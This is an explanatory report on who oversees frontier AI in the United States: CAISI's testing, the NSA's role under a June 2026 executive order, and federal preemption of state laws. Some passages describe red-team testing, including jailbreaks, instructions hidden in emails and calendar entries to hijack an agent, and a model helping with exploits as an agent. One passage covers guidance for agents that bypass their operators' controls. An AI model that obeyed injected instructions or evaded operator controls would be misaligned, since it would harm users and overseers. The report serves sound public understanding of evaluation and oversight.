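# Who should oversee frontier AI in the United States: civilian or security agencies, and federal or state law

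## What are the two disputes, and which bodies are involved?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. No single body oversees them in the United States, and two disputes concern who should. The first, within the federal government, is over whether a civilian standards office or the defence and intelligence agencies should test the models and act on the results. The second, between the federal government and the states, is over whether a federal standard should override state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites a trade group's count of 131 state AI laws passed in 2025, though that figure covers AI laws of every kind.

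The two disputes affect each other. If Congress overrides state rules, oversight of developers depends on the federal government, which might assign it to a strong body, a weak one or none at all. So a person can reasonably favour a single national rulebook under one federal overseer and oppose it under another.

### What a frontier model is, and why governments test one before release

Legislators who want to regulate frontier models must define which models count. Many set a threshold of 10^26 computing operations used in training. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, uses that threshold, and so did HB 286, a Utah bill that died in the state senate in 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

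President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 uses a different test. It defines a "covered frontier model" as one whose cyber capabilities, meaning its skill at attacking or defending computer systems, pass a classified threshold. The choice of test affects who can oversee a model. A developer can count its own training operations and report the total, but someone has to test a model's cyber skill, and that tester needs a security clearance if the threshold is secret.

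Cyber capability also shows why governments want to test a model before its release. A model with strong cyber skills can read a program's code, find a flaw that lets an outsider in, and write software to exploit it. The program's owner can use this help to find and patch the flaw, while a criminal can use it to break in. Before release, only the developer and people it gives access to can use the model. After release, owners and criminals can both use it, and whoever acts faster has the advantage.

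Testing a model before release gives defenders a head start. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the aim of the 2026 order in roughly those terms, as giving agencies time to test a model for offensive and defensive uses before the public has it. Developers may also give early access to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order itself, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), allows the government to have the model for up to 30 days before those partners do.

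Such a test is usually called a pre-deployment evaluation. It checks what dangerous tasks the model can do and whether its safeguards stop it from doing them for the wrong person. Results on the two can differ, as a recent chemistry test shows. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a benchmark (a standardised test for AI) that the company Scale AI built with the government's civilian testing centre. Its 600 chemistry questions are dual-use, meaning that the answers could serve good or bad ends. On capability, Scale reports that the roughly 30 frontier models it tested were generally right about half the time, with the best at about 67 per cent. The safeguards looked poor, because even when a model recognised a question as potentially dual-use, it answered in most cases. Scale restricts access to the questions because a model that has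 seen a test during training can score well without having the skill.

Question-and-answer tests are limited because many models now work as agents, which carry out a task over many steps with little human prompting. Checking only the end result can miss what happened along the way. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent evaluations, gives the example of an agent that books the correct flight. The agent passes a test that checks only the booking, but an evaluator has to read through all the steps to tell whether it made a serious mistake before booking.

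### Five jobs that go by the name of oversight

People who argue about AI oversight often treat five separate jobs as one: measuring a model, setting a standard, deciding whether the developer may release the model, enforcing rules, and responding to incidents.

Car safety regulation shows the difference between measuring and setting standards. According to the Associated Press, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration runs cars with crash test dummies into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national safety standards. The tests measure how hard a dummy's head hits the dashboard, but the results alone can't determine how hard a hit the standard should allow. An AI evaluation is also a measurement, and someone still has to decide which score is too dangerous.

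With cars, the same agency does both jobs in public. Federal AI testing has been less open. On 3 August 2026 the White House said it had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, but it did not disclose the document or the testing metrics, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). It had still not released the framework in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News).

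A body can measure a model and publish a standard without having the power to permit, delay or block the model's release. President Trump disclaimed this power, at least for the new framework, in Executive Order 14409, whose section on frontier models authorises no mandatory licence or preclearance.

Much of current federal AI policy has no enforcement, meaning no fines, lawsuits or prosecution to make people comply. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) sets out the accord's single page of voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and outside evaluation. On 3 December, officials and the signatories agreed on some dates, including 31 December for hiring an external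 auditor, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. A company that misses that date does not violate federal law.

Incident response starts once something has gone wrong, or may have. In October 2026, NIST in the Commerce Department, the NSA in the Defense Department and CISA in the Department of Homeland Security jointly issued ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents bypass their operators' controls without being told to. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists among them watching for unexpected activity, confirming that the agents are contained before they resume work, and notifying the government.

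The body that tests a model may not be the one that decides whether to block it. In 2026 the administration blocked access to Mythos and Fable, two models from the developer Anthropic. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the government's civilian testing centre, CAISI, seems to have run its own tests days earlier, but the Commerce Department formally made the decision. Nobody in the federal government was legally required to consider CAISI's findings.

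### The federal bodies

Seven of the bodies that matter most are civilian:

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Department of Commerce, is a science and standards agency. It develops measurement methods and voluntary guidelines, and it does not regulate.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the testing office inside NIST. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. That longer name has been the official one since autumn 2026, but the office did most of the work that people now argue about as CAISI.
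- The Bureau of Industry and Security, also in Commerce, controls exports of sensitive technology such as advanced chips. Its decisions bind companies, and the sums involved are large: Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and helps the operators of critical infrastructure. It can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies.
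- The National Cyber Director is a White House official who coordinates cyber policy across the government.
- The Treasury is the finance ministry. Under Executive Order 14409 it also has the task of forming a clearinghouse through which government and industry coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair business practices and protects competition. In July 2026 it entered the quarrel with the states by proposing a policy statement under which some state AI laws would give way to federal law.

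Two belong to defence or intelligence:

- The National Security Agency (NSA) sits inside the Department of Defense, which the administration also calls the Department of War. It intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government systems, and its director decides which models count as covered frontier models.
- The Director of National Intelligence heads the country's intelligence agencies. The current director, Jay Clayton, also chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a group that President Trump announced on 4 October 2026 to coordinate federal AI policy. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* gives its reported vice chairs, who include the FTC's chairman and a senior Defense Department official, and its deadline of 120 days for a report on AI's risks.

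A civilian body can still handle security, because "civilian" describes only its place in government. CISA and the Treasury are civilian and have security tasks, and CAISI spends much of its effort on hacking and weapons risks, in coordination with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. So the dispute is only partly about subject matter. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that the administration is framing model safety as a national security question that calls for executive discretion and secrecy, and that consumer protection, privacy and civil rights suffer as a result. Classified testing does have an advantage, since it can use methods that the government would not want to publish.

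### Preemption: floors, ceilings and moratoriums

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law displaces a state law that conflicts with it, which lawyers call preemption. Congress can state explicitly in a statute that it preempts state law, or a court can infer preemption, for instance because nobody could obey both laws at once. How much state law survives depends on the form of preemption Congress chooses.

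The federal minimum wage is a floor. Employers everywhere must pay at least that much, and states may require more, as many do. If Congress barred states from requiring more, the federal minimum would also be a ceiling, and workers in states with higher minimums would lose the wage that state law now guarantees. A moratorium would forbid states to pass or enforce any wage laws for a set period, such as ten years. Congress might set a federal minimum for those years or leave workers without one.

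Moratoriums, ceilings and floors have all appeared in AI policy. A budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws until the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced a year later, would set a ceiling by barring new state obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November 2026 one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, published an outline that would turn this clause into a floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

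A floor is harder to apply to AI than to wages, where $15 is plainly more than $10. Suppose federal law required a public audit every two years and a state required a confidential one every year. Neither rule is plainly more protective, so a court or an agency would have to decide which is. Broadband Breakfast lists who would make that decision as one of the questions still open under Trahan's outline.

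President Trump has also moved against state AI laws without a statute from Congress. Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court. An executive order instructs federal agencies, and one of the points in dispute is whether it can affect state law by itself.

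Positions on preemption do not follow party lines very closely. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports on a Washington panel held on 1 December 2026. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, argued there that states act because Congress has not. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, although his Utah proposal would make AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, wanted one consistent standard in all 50 states and said that conflicting rules burden small firms most. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center accepted the value of consistency, provided that Congress matches the strongest protections the states have written.

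### Timeline

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Congressional Research Service |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump rescinds Executive Order 14110 | Congressional Research Service |
| 1 July 2025 | The Senate votes 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill | Broadband Breakfast |
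| 11 December 2025 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14365 on state AI laws | Federal Register |
| 2 June 2026 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI and cybersecurity | Federal Register |
| 23 July 2026 | Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act | Broadband Breakfast |
| 3 August 2026 | The White House says it has finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models | Wang |
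| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Crowell & Moring |
| 19 November 2026 | Trahan publishes an outline that converts the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause into a floor | Broadband Breakfast |
| 3 December 2026 | Administration officials and the Accord's signatories set dates for its first steps | CNA |

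## What does the civilian testing centre do, and how was it restricted?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) started as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up inside NIST after Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The institute had no power to demand models from developers, so it had to ask for them. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their major new models before and after release.

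President Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office, but the institute survived. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reshaped it and renamed it CAISI in 2025, dropping the word "safety". OpenAI and Anthropic kept their relationships with it, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report from June 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order, signed by Trump on 29 September 2026, replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". CAISI's official name changed again to match.

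Under Lutnick, CAISI became the industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI systems. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directions and the AI Action Plan, the White House's policy programme of July 2025. Counting OpenAI and Anthropic, at least five large American developers had agreed to testing. The government soon took down NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, but a press-release service kept the text, which describes how CAISI works with a developer.

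### How CAISI tests a model

CAISI tests American models with the developer's consent. Its agreements with developers let it evaluate a model before and after public release and do research with the company. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on models that were still unreleased.

The developer then supplies the model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. Suppose a model can write a working attack on a web browser but has been trained to refuse. An evaluator who tests the public version will record a refusal and learn little about the model's ability to write such attacks. That ability matters because a user may later find a wording that gets past the refusal.

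Safeguards come in two layers, and a developer can remove one without the other. Model-level safeguards are refusals the developer trains into the model. System-level safeguards are separate filters that check users' requests and the model's answers.

Some testing can take place in classified settings. NIST's announcement doesn't describe any particular classified test, but a weapons expert with a clearance could, for example, ask the model a question whose correct answer is secret and judge how close its answer is.

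CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which brings together specialists from several agencies. Evaluators from across the government may join a test, and they regularly give feedback through the taskforce. National security specialists therefore already took part in testing before the June 2026 order gave the NSA its new task, while the civilian office ran the process and dealt with the companies.

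Finally, CAISI shares its findings with the developer, who may fix the problems or release the model unchanged. Outsiders can see little of this stage. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list no vulnerabilities found by CAISI, though they credit several to its British counterpart. The documents don't show whether CAISI found less or the companies kept its findings confidential.

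CAISI also works on testing methods. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) lists a partnership with the nonprofit OpenMined, begun in March 2026, on evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential. It also lists one with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, on ways to evaluate AI systems.

### What one published assessment found

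CAISI's recent public assessments have largely concerned Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* covered a model that Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released that November. Many of these models are open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the trained model for anyone to download and run, so CAISI can test them without an agreement with the developer.

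CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes in detail how the centre tested one model. The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI downloaded the model, ran it on its own servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that it had set the model up properly. For comparison, it tested American models through cloud services. In the capability tests, it used versions of the American models with system-level filters turned off but trained refusals still in place.

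These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Build attacks on known browser flaws | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | Solve hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench | Rewrite software in another programming language | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
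| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported faults in real software | 75.3 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| FrontierScience | Answer olympiad-level science questions | 74.5 | 83.0 | 79.5 | 79.0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Solve advanced school mathematics problems | 98.6 | 99.5 | 97.1 | 100.0 |

ExploitBench uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has up to 300 messages to build the most powerful attack it can. The test has 16 markers of progress, which range from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses. GLM-5.2 reached about a fifth of the available markers and Mythos Preview more than half. The mathematics scores, by contrast, are so close to 100 that they barely differ between the models.

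The two software tests show why CAISI writes some of its own. GLM-5.2 came within six points of GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, whose problems are public, but trailed it by 36 points on PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had claimed that its coding ability fell roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Exposure to the public problems in training may have raised GLM-5.2's score on SWE-Bench Verified, but the two tests also measure different skills, which may explain part of the gap.

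To combine many tests into one figure, CAISI borrows a method from exam scoring called item response theory. It gives each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI then finds the capability and difficulty values that best fit the results. For the overall scale, those results came from 35 models and 15 benchmarks. A gain of 400 points on CAISI's charts multiplies the odds of success by ten, so a model with an even chance at a task would rise to about a 91 per cent chance.

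By this measure, GLM-5.2 roughly matched GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall capability and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in cyber capability. This put it about six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber capability at its release. Scoring each model with a single number assumes that tasks keep the same order of difficulty for every model, which won't hold if a model is unusually good at a particular subject. CAISI partly deals with this by fitting a separate scale for cyber.

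CAISI tested safeguards separately, this time with the American models' filters on. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. But it never refused when it worked as an agent on ten ExploitBench tasks. CAISI concluded that the safeguards do not fully prevent the model from helping with an attack when the request is not framed as overtly malicious.

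GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did. CAISI scored the responses for compliance and detail but not accuracy, so the result doesn't show whether the answers would have worked.

GLM-5.2 did well on another security test, in which CAISI hid instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents to see whether an outsider could take control of the model while it worked as an agent. None of the publicly available attacks succeeded, but GLM-5.2 resisted attacks developed by CAISI's automated system less well than the American models did.

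Someone using the public version of Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 would probably get less help with an attack than the table suggests, because the filters would be on. Anyone who runs GLM-5.2 on their own machines can remove its refusals, so its safeguard results understate how easily people could misuse it.

CAISI completed the assessment on 8 July, and NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives 17 July as the release date. The 21-page report includes the scores, margins of error and test settings, but CAISI keeps PortBench and its safeguard questions private. Although the report is about a Chinese model, it also published figures on how well Mythos Preview can hack.

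### A small budget and no statute

CAISI has about $15 million this year, according to Transformer. Congress appropriated $10 million, and the rest is half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to government technology. A November Associated Press report, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), puts the funding at $10 million a year, which matches the appropriation without the loan. The British institute has several times as much by either figure.

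No statute defines CAISI's duties. The executive branch assigned them and can take them away. They include managing the agreements with developers, testing foreign models and, at least in theory, coordinating other agencies on AI risks. Developers don't have to submit models, and both developers and other agencies are free to ignore CAISI's findings. Several bills in Congress would put its role into law.

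So CAISI depends on companies that want to work with it and on superiors who let it publish. Getting permission to publish had been a problem before 2026. A former State Department official, writing in Just Security, recalls that CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do. If this one official's recollection is right, a civilian department was holding back CAISI's findings long before national security officials took a closer interest.

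### April to June 2026

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director in April 2026, and the White House forced him out four days later. His removal is well established, but the reason is less certain. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* relays a Washington Post account that the White House acted after realising Burns had worked for Anthropic, with which the administration was feuding. The Wall Street Journal's report in Hindustan Times attributes a similar explanation to unnamed officials. The timing makes the explanation plausible, since his employment history was hardly new information about his competence. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, replaced him.

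In May, CAISI's announcement of the three new agreements disappeared from the government's website. Edwards had reported its contents on 6 May. According to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed it without explanation. Unnamed people told the Journal that the White House ordered the removal and that officials wanted the announcement gone while they completed the executive order on advanced AI. Neither outlet reports that the agreements ended.

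Trump signed that order, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. About a week later the Journal, again citing anonymous sources, reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies put the order into effect. The sources said CAISI was still testing models internally. They also said some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

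In its reply, the White House neither confirmed nor denied the halt. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, called the president's AI agenda "a whole-of-government effort" and said the administration was working closely together. She said Cairncross was doing excellent work to protect Americans while promoting innovation.

The White House had just published a national security memo whose section on AI threats mentions security officials but not CAISI. That is consistent with the anonymous account of a shift towards security officials, but it doesn't show that anyone ordered CAISI to stop publishing. OpenAI, meanwhile, had called for CAISI to get more resources and responsibilities, and its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, praised the office's testing to reporters.

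David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, warned that an overzealous testing process, no matter who ran it, could slow the release of models. A developer might prefer CAISI to a security agency and still share that concern.

### What CAISI has published since

If the halt took the form the Journal described, it was either brief or partial. NIST released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July. Six days later it released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a new model from Moonshot AI that CAISI tested jointly with the British institute. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 at attacking software but was far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

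Officials have not publicly explained why these two reports came out. They may have lifted the halt or made an exception for Chinese models. Both reports concern Chinese models, so they don't show whether CAISI was free to publish an assessment of an unreleased American one.

Between the two releases, CAISI lost its second director in three months. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reports that the Commerce Department confirmed Fall's resignation on 20 July and named Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, as acting head. A department official indicated that everyone had understood from the start that Fall's appointment was temporary. CAISI still had no permanent director in early November.

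CAISI does not appear to have published another model assessment after 23 July. Members of Congress began to ask in August why the reports had stopped. Khanna (2026), a Democratic representative from California, cited the Kimi K3 assessment in a letter about CAISI to the Commerce Department on 13 August. The Associated Press wrote in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". That seems right for model assessments since late July, but it is too broad for CAISI's work as a whole.

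CAISI has continued to publish guidance. In October, CAISI, the NSA and CISA issued voluntary practices for handling AI incidents, drawing on CAISI's experience of testing frontier models securely. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, according to ExecutiveGov. Later that month, Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it had developed with CAISI under a partnership dating from February 2025. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, but they found no such pattern, FedScoop reports.

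On 24 November CAISI asked for comments on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the help a model gives someone beyond what they already know. An uplift study is more practical than a quiz, because a model may answer hard chemistry questions correctly and still add little for someone who could have found the answers in a textbook. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) sets a deadline of 22 February for comments. The guide could help others run better tests, but it won't give the public results for any particular model.

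Control over CAISI's staff has also moved towards the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites an October report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to transfer three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. An unnamed White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

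The White House may not have simply taken CAISI away from Commerce. According to the same report, a senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick himself had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier, which would have been around April, before the June order.

Two former officials gave the Associated Press (AP) a compatible account in November, saying that the administration had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that working closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

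## What role did the June 2026 executive order give the NSA?

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the NSA a formal role in testing commercial AI models. Section 3 makes the NSA's director responsible for deciding when a model's hacking ability is high enough for special handling. The NSA shares the rest of the work with the Treasury and CISA, and the order gives none of them the power to stop a release.

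### From a 90-day draft to a 30-day order

The order grew out of worry about one model, Anthropic's Mythos. In April 2026 Anthropic limited it to a select group of organisations because of its ability to find software flaws, which alarmed governments, banks and utility companies. By early May the White House was seeking experts to advise on a possible government review of new models. Gold (2026), in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*, called such a review a departure from the administration's light-touch approach. A White House spokesperson dismissed talk of executive orders as speculation.

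A draft order would have given the government a voluntary 90-day period to vet a model before release, but in May the administration put off signing it because of policy concerns, according to Traders Union's *White House delay on AI testing order raises regulatory risk*. A legal analysis on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' work, describes several abrupt reversals. Some officials feared what hackers could do with advanced models, while others feared that safety reviews would stifle innovation. The analysis treats the cut from 90 days to 30 as the compromise between the two groups.

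The difference between a 90-day and a 30-day window is large for a company with foreign competitors. CAISI put the Chinese model GLM-5.2 about four months behind the best American models in cyber capability. Holding a model back for the full 90 days would use up most of a lead that size, and holding it back for 30 days would use up about a quarter.

On the day Trump signed the final version, Anthropic announced that it was widening access to Mythos from roughly 50 organisations to 200. So Anthropic was already choosing its early users when the order invited the government to help choose them.

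### Who leads and who is only consulted

Section 3 of the order has three officials lead work on a classified benchmark that measures a model's cyber skill and a voluntary framework for handling the models that score highly. The officials are the Secretary of the Treasury, the Secretary of Defense acting through the NSA's director, and the Secretary of Homeland Security acting through CISA's director. Trump gave them 60 days, until 1 August.

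The lead agencies had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, and the Secretary of Commerce acting through the director of NIST. NIST is therefore not a lead agency, though it is easy to mistake for one because CAISI, which is part of NIST, was already testing unreleased models. The order doesn't name CAISI.

NIST has even less of a role in the NSA director's decision. Before deciding, the director must consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director and, as appropriate, others in the Defense Department. Neither NIST nor the Treasury is on that list, although the Treasury is a lead agency for the benchmark.

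Summaries of the order differ on which agency leads. The law firm Ropes & Gray describes a group of agencies led by the NSA. The Congressional Research Service lists the NSA first for the benchmark and the Treasury first for the framework. The text in the Federal Register gives the three leads equal status for both.

The NSA had AI specialists before the June 2026 order. General Joshua Rudd, who directs the agency, also leads US Cyber Command, the military's command for cyber operations. In May he announced a task force across both organisations to work out how to run commercial AI models safely on the most secret networks. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* reports that most of the task force's technical expertise would come from the NSA's AI Security Center.

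### Following one model through the process

Suppose a developer trains a model called Heron that is unusually good at finding software flaws. The developer plans to give it to some banks and power companies on 1 March and to the public on 1 April.

The developer starts by asking the government whether Heron is a "covered frontier model". This step is voluntary, since section 3 contains no duty to report a model and no penalty for not reporting one. Ropes & Gray points out that the criteria are classified, so even a developer that wants to cooperate may not know in advance whether its model meets them. The public also had no chance to comment on the criteria, although it usually can comment on federal standards.

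Government evaluators then benchmark Heron on advanced cyber capabilities alone, so a model that gave dangerous help with chemistry but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The benchmarking process is secret, and the lead agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which the order does not define. The order also does not specify whose staff run the tests. In July, the Congressional Research Service raised both this gap and funding with Congress, because the order relies on money that agencies already have.

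If Heron passes the threshold, the government designates it a covered frontier model, which places no new legal duty on the developer. The order has no procedure for contesting a designation, and section 5 rules out using the order itself as grounds for a lawsuit against the government. But a developer that objects can stop cooperating.

Next, the developer may give the government access to Heron for up to 30 days before the date on which it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". News reports often describe this instead as a window before public release, as Forlini (2026) does in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Heron's partners get it on 1 March, so the government's window opens on 30 January at the earliest. By the public release on 1 April, the government could have had Heron for about two months. The order doesn't set the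 length of the gap between the partners' access and the public's, or explain what happens if a developer skips the partners and releases a model directly to the public.

Access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These protect the developer, but the order leaves their details to the framework. They matter because an attacker who broke into the agencies' systems might learn a great deal about Heron. The Congressional Research Service warned that gathering sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could attract attackers.

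The developer and the government then choose Heron's trusted partners together. Banks and power companies are likely candidates, because one stated purpose of early access is to strengthen critical infrastructure. But the order contains no selection criteria, as the Mondaq analysis notes. A bank on the list could use Heron to find and fix its own security flaws a month before its competitors could, so a place on the list has commercial as well as security value. The order doesn't specify who prevails if the developer and the government disagree. Because the arrangement is voluntary, the developer could presumably use its own list.

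On 1 April the developer releases Heron. Section 3 does not require it to wait for the government's results or to fix anything the evaluators found. The section expressly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limit applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including the export controls that the Commerce Department used against two Anthropic models later in June.

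That may be why companies hesitate to treat the process as optional. Industry executives have said that bypassing the review would be risky, particularly if safety concerns emerged afterwards (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, Wall Street Journal). Ropes & Gray expects informal pressure to build gradually on companies that stay out while their competitors take part.

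### What the NSA's director decides

The sentence that gives the NSA its special role is ambiguous. The order directs the lead agencies to develop the benchmark and "determine the threshold" at which a model counts as covered. It then states: "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA".

The order is most naturally read as having the director set the threshold, because the previous sentence directs the agencies to determine it. But the order later describes developers engaging the government "to determine whether" a particular model meets the designation, so the director might instead decide whether each model qualifies, or do both.

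Suppose Heron scores 63 out of 100 on the benchmark. If the director has set the threshold at 60, Heron is covered, and any competent tester with a clearance, including someone from CAISI, could have established that. If the director decides only individual cases, the Treasury and CISA have a say in setting the threshold. CISA might want it lower so that hospitals and utilities get more warning, while the Treasury might worry about burdening companies.

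A less precise threshold would give more power to whoever applies it. People familiar with the finished framework told the Journal that it covers models with state-of-the-art cyber capabilities, as measured by performance benchmarks, and that the White House and developers could interpret this differently. Two honest evaluators could therefore disagree about whether Heron's 63 meant it was covered.

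The legal commentary doesn't settle the point. Ropes & Gray refers to the director's "final determination" and the Mondaq analysis to "such determinations", but neither says what these determinations include. The agencies may have resolved the question in classified documents, which outsiders can't check.

### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

On 5 June, three days after the order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which guides the defence and intelligence agencies. The order mainly covers testing models and defending computer systems, and the memorandum mainly covers using AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum directs those agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff. The systems they adopt must be reliable and controllable and operate within the law.

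Under the memorandum, agencies should also avoid relying too heavily on any one supplier, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*. An agency that followed this advice would want access to several companies' best models, even if it had no doubts about their safety.

NSPM-11 also gives the NSA the job of helping to protect the developers. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes an instruction to guard frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries. The NSA does this through its AI Security Center, alongside the Secretaries of Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. The work could include joint testing and research, but the Congressional Research Service does not list the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, among those responsible for it.

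As a result, the NSA tests models from the same companies that it buys from and advises on security. A developer that hopes to sell to intelligence agencies has a commercial reason to submit its model for a voluntary test. The NSA has a reason to want early access even to a model that poses little danger.

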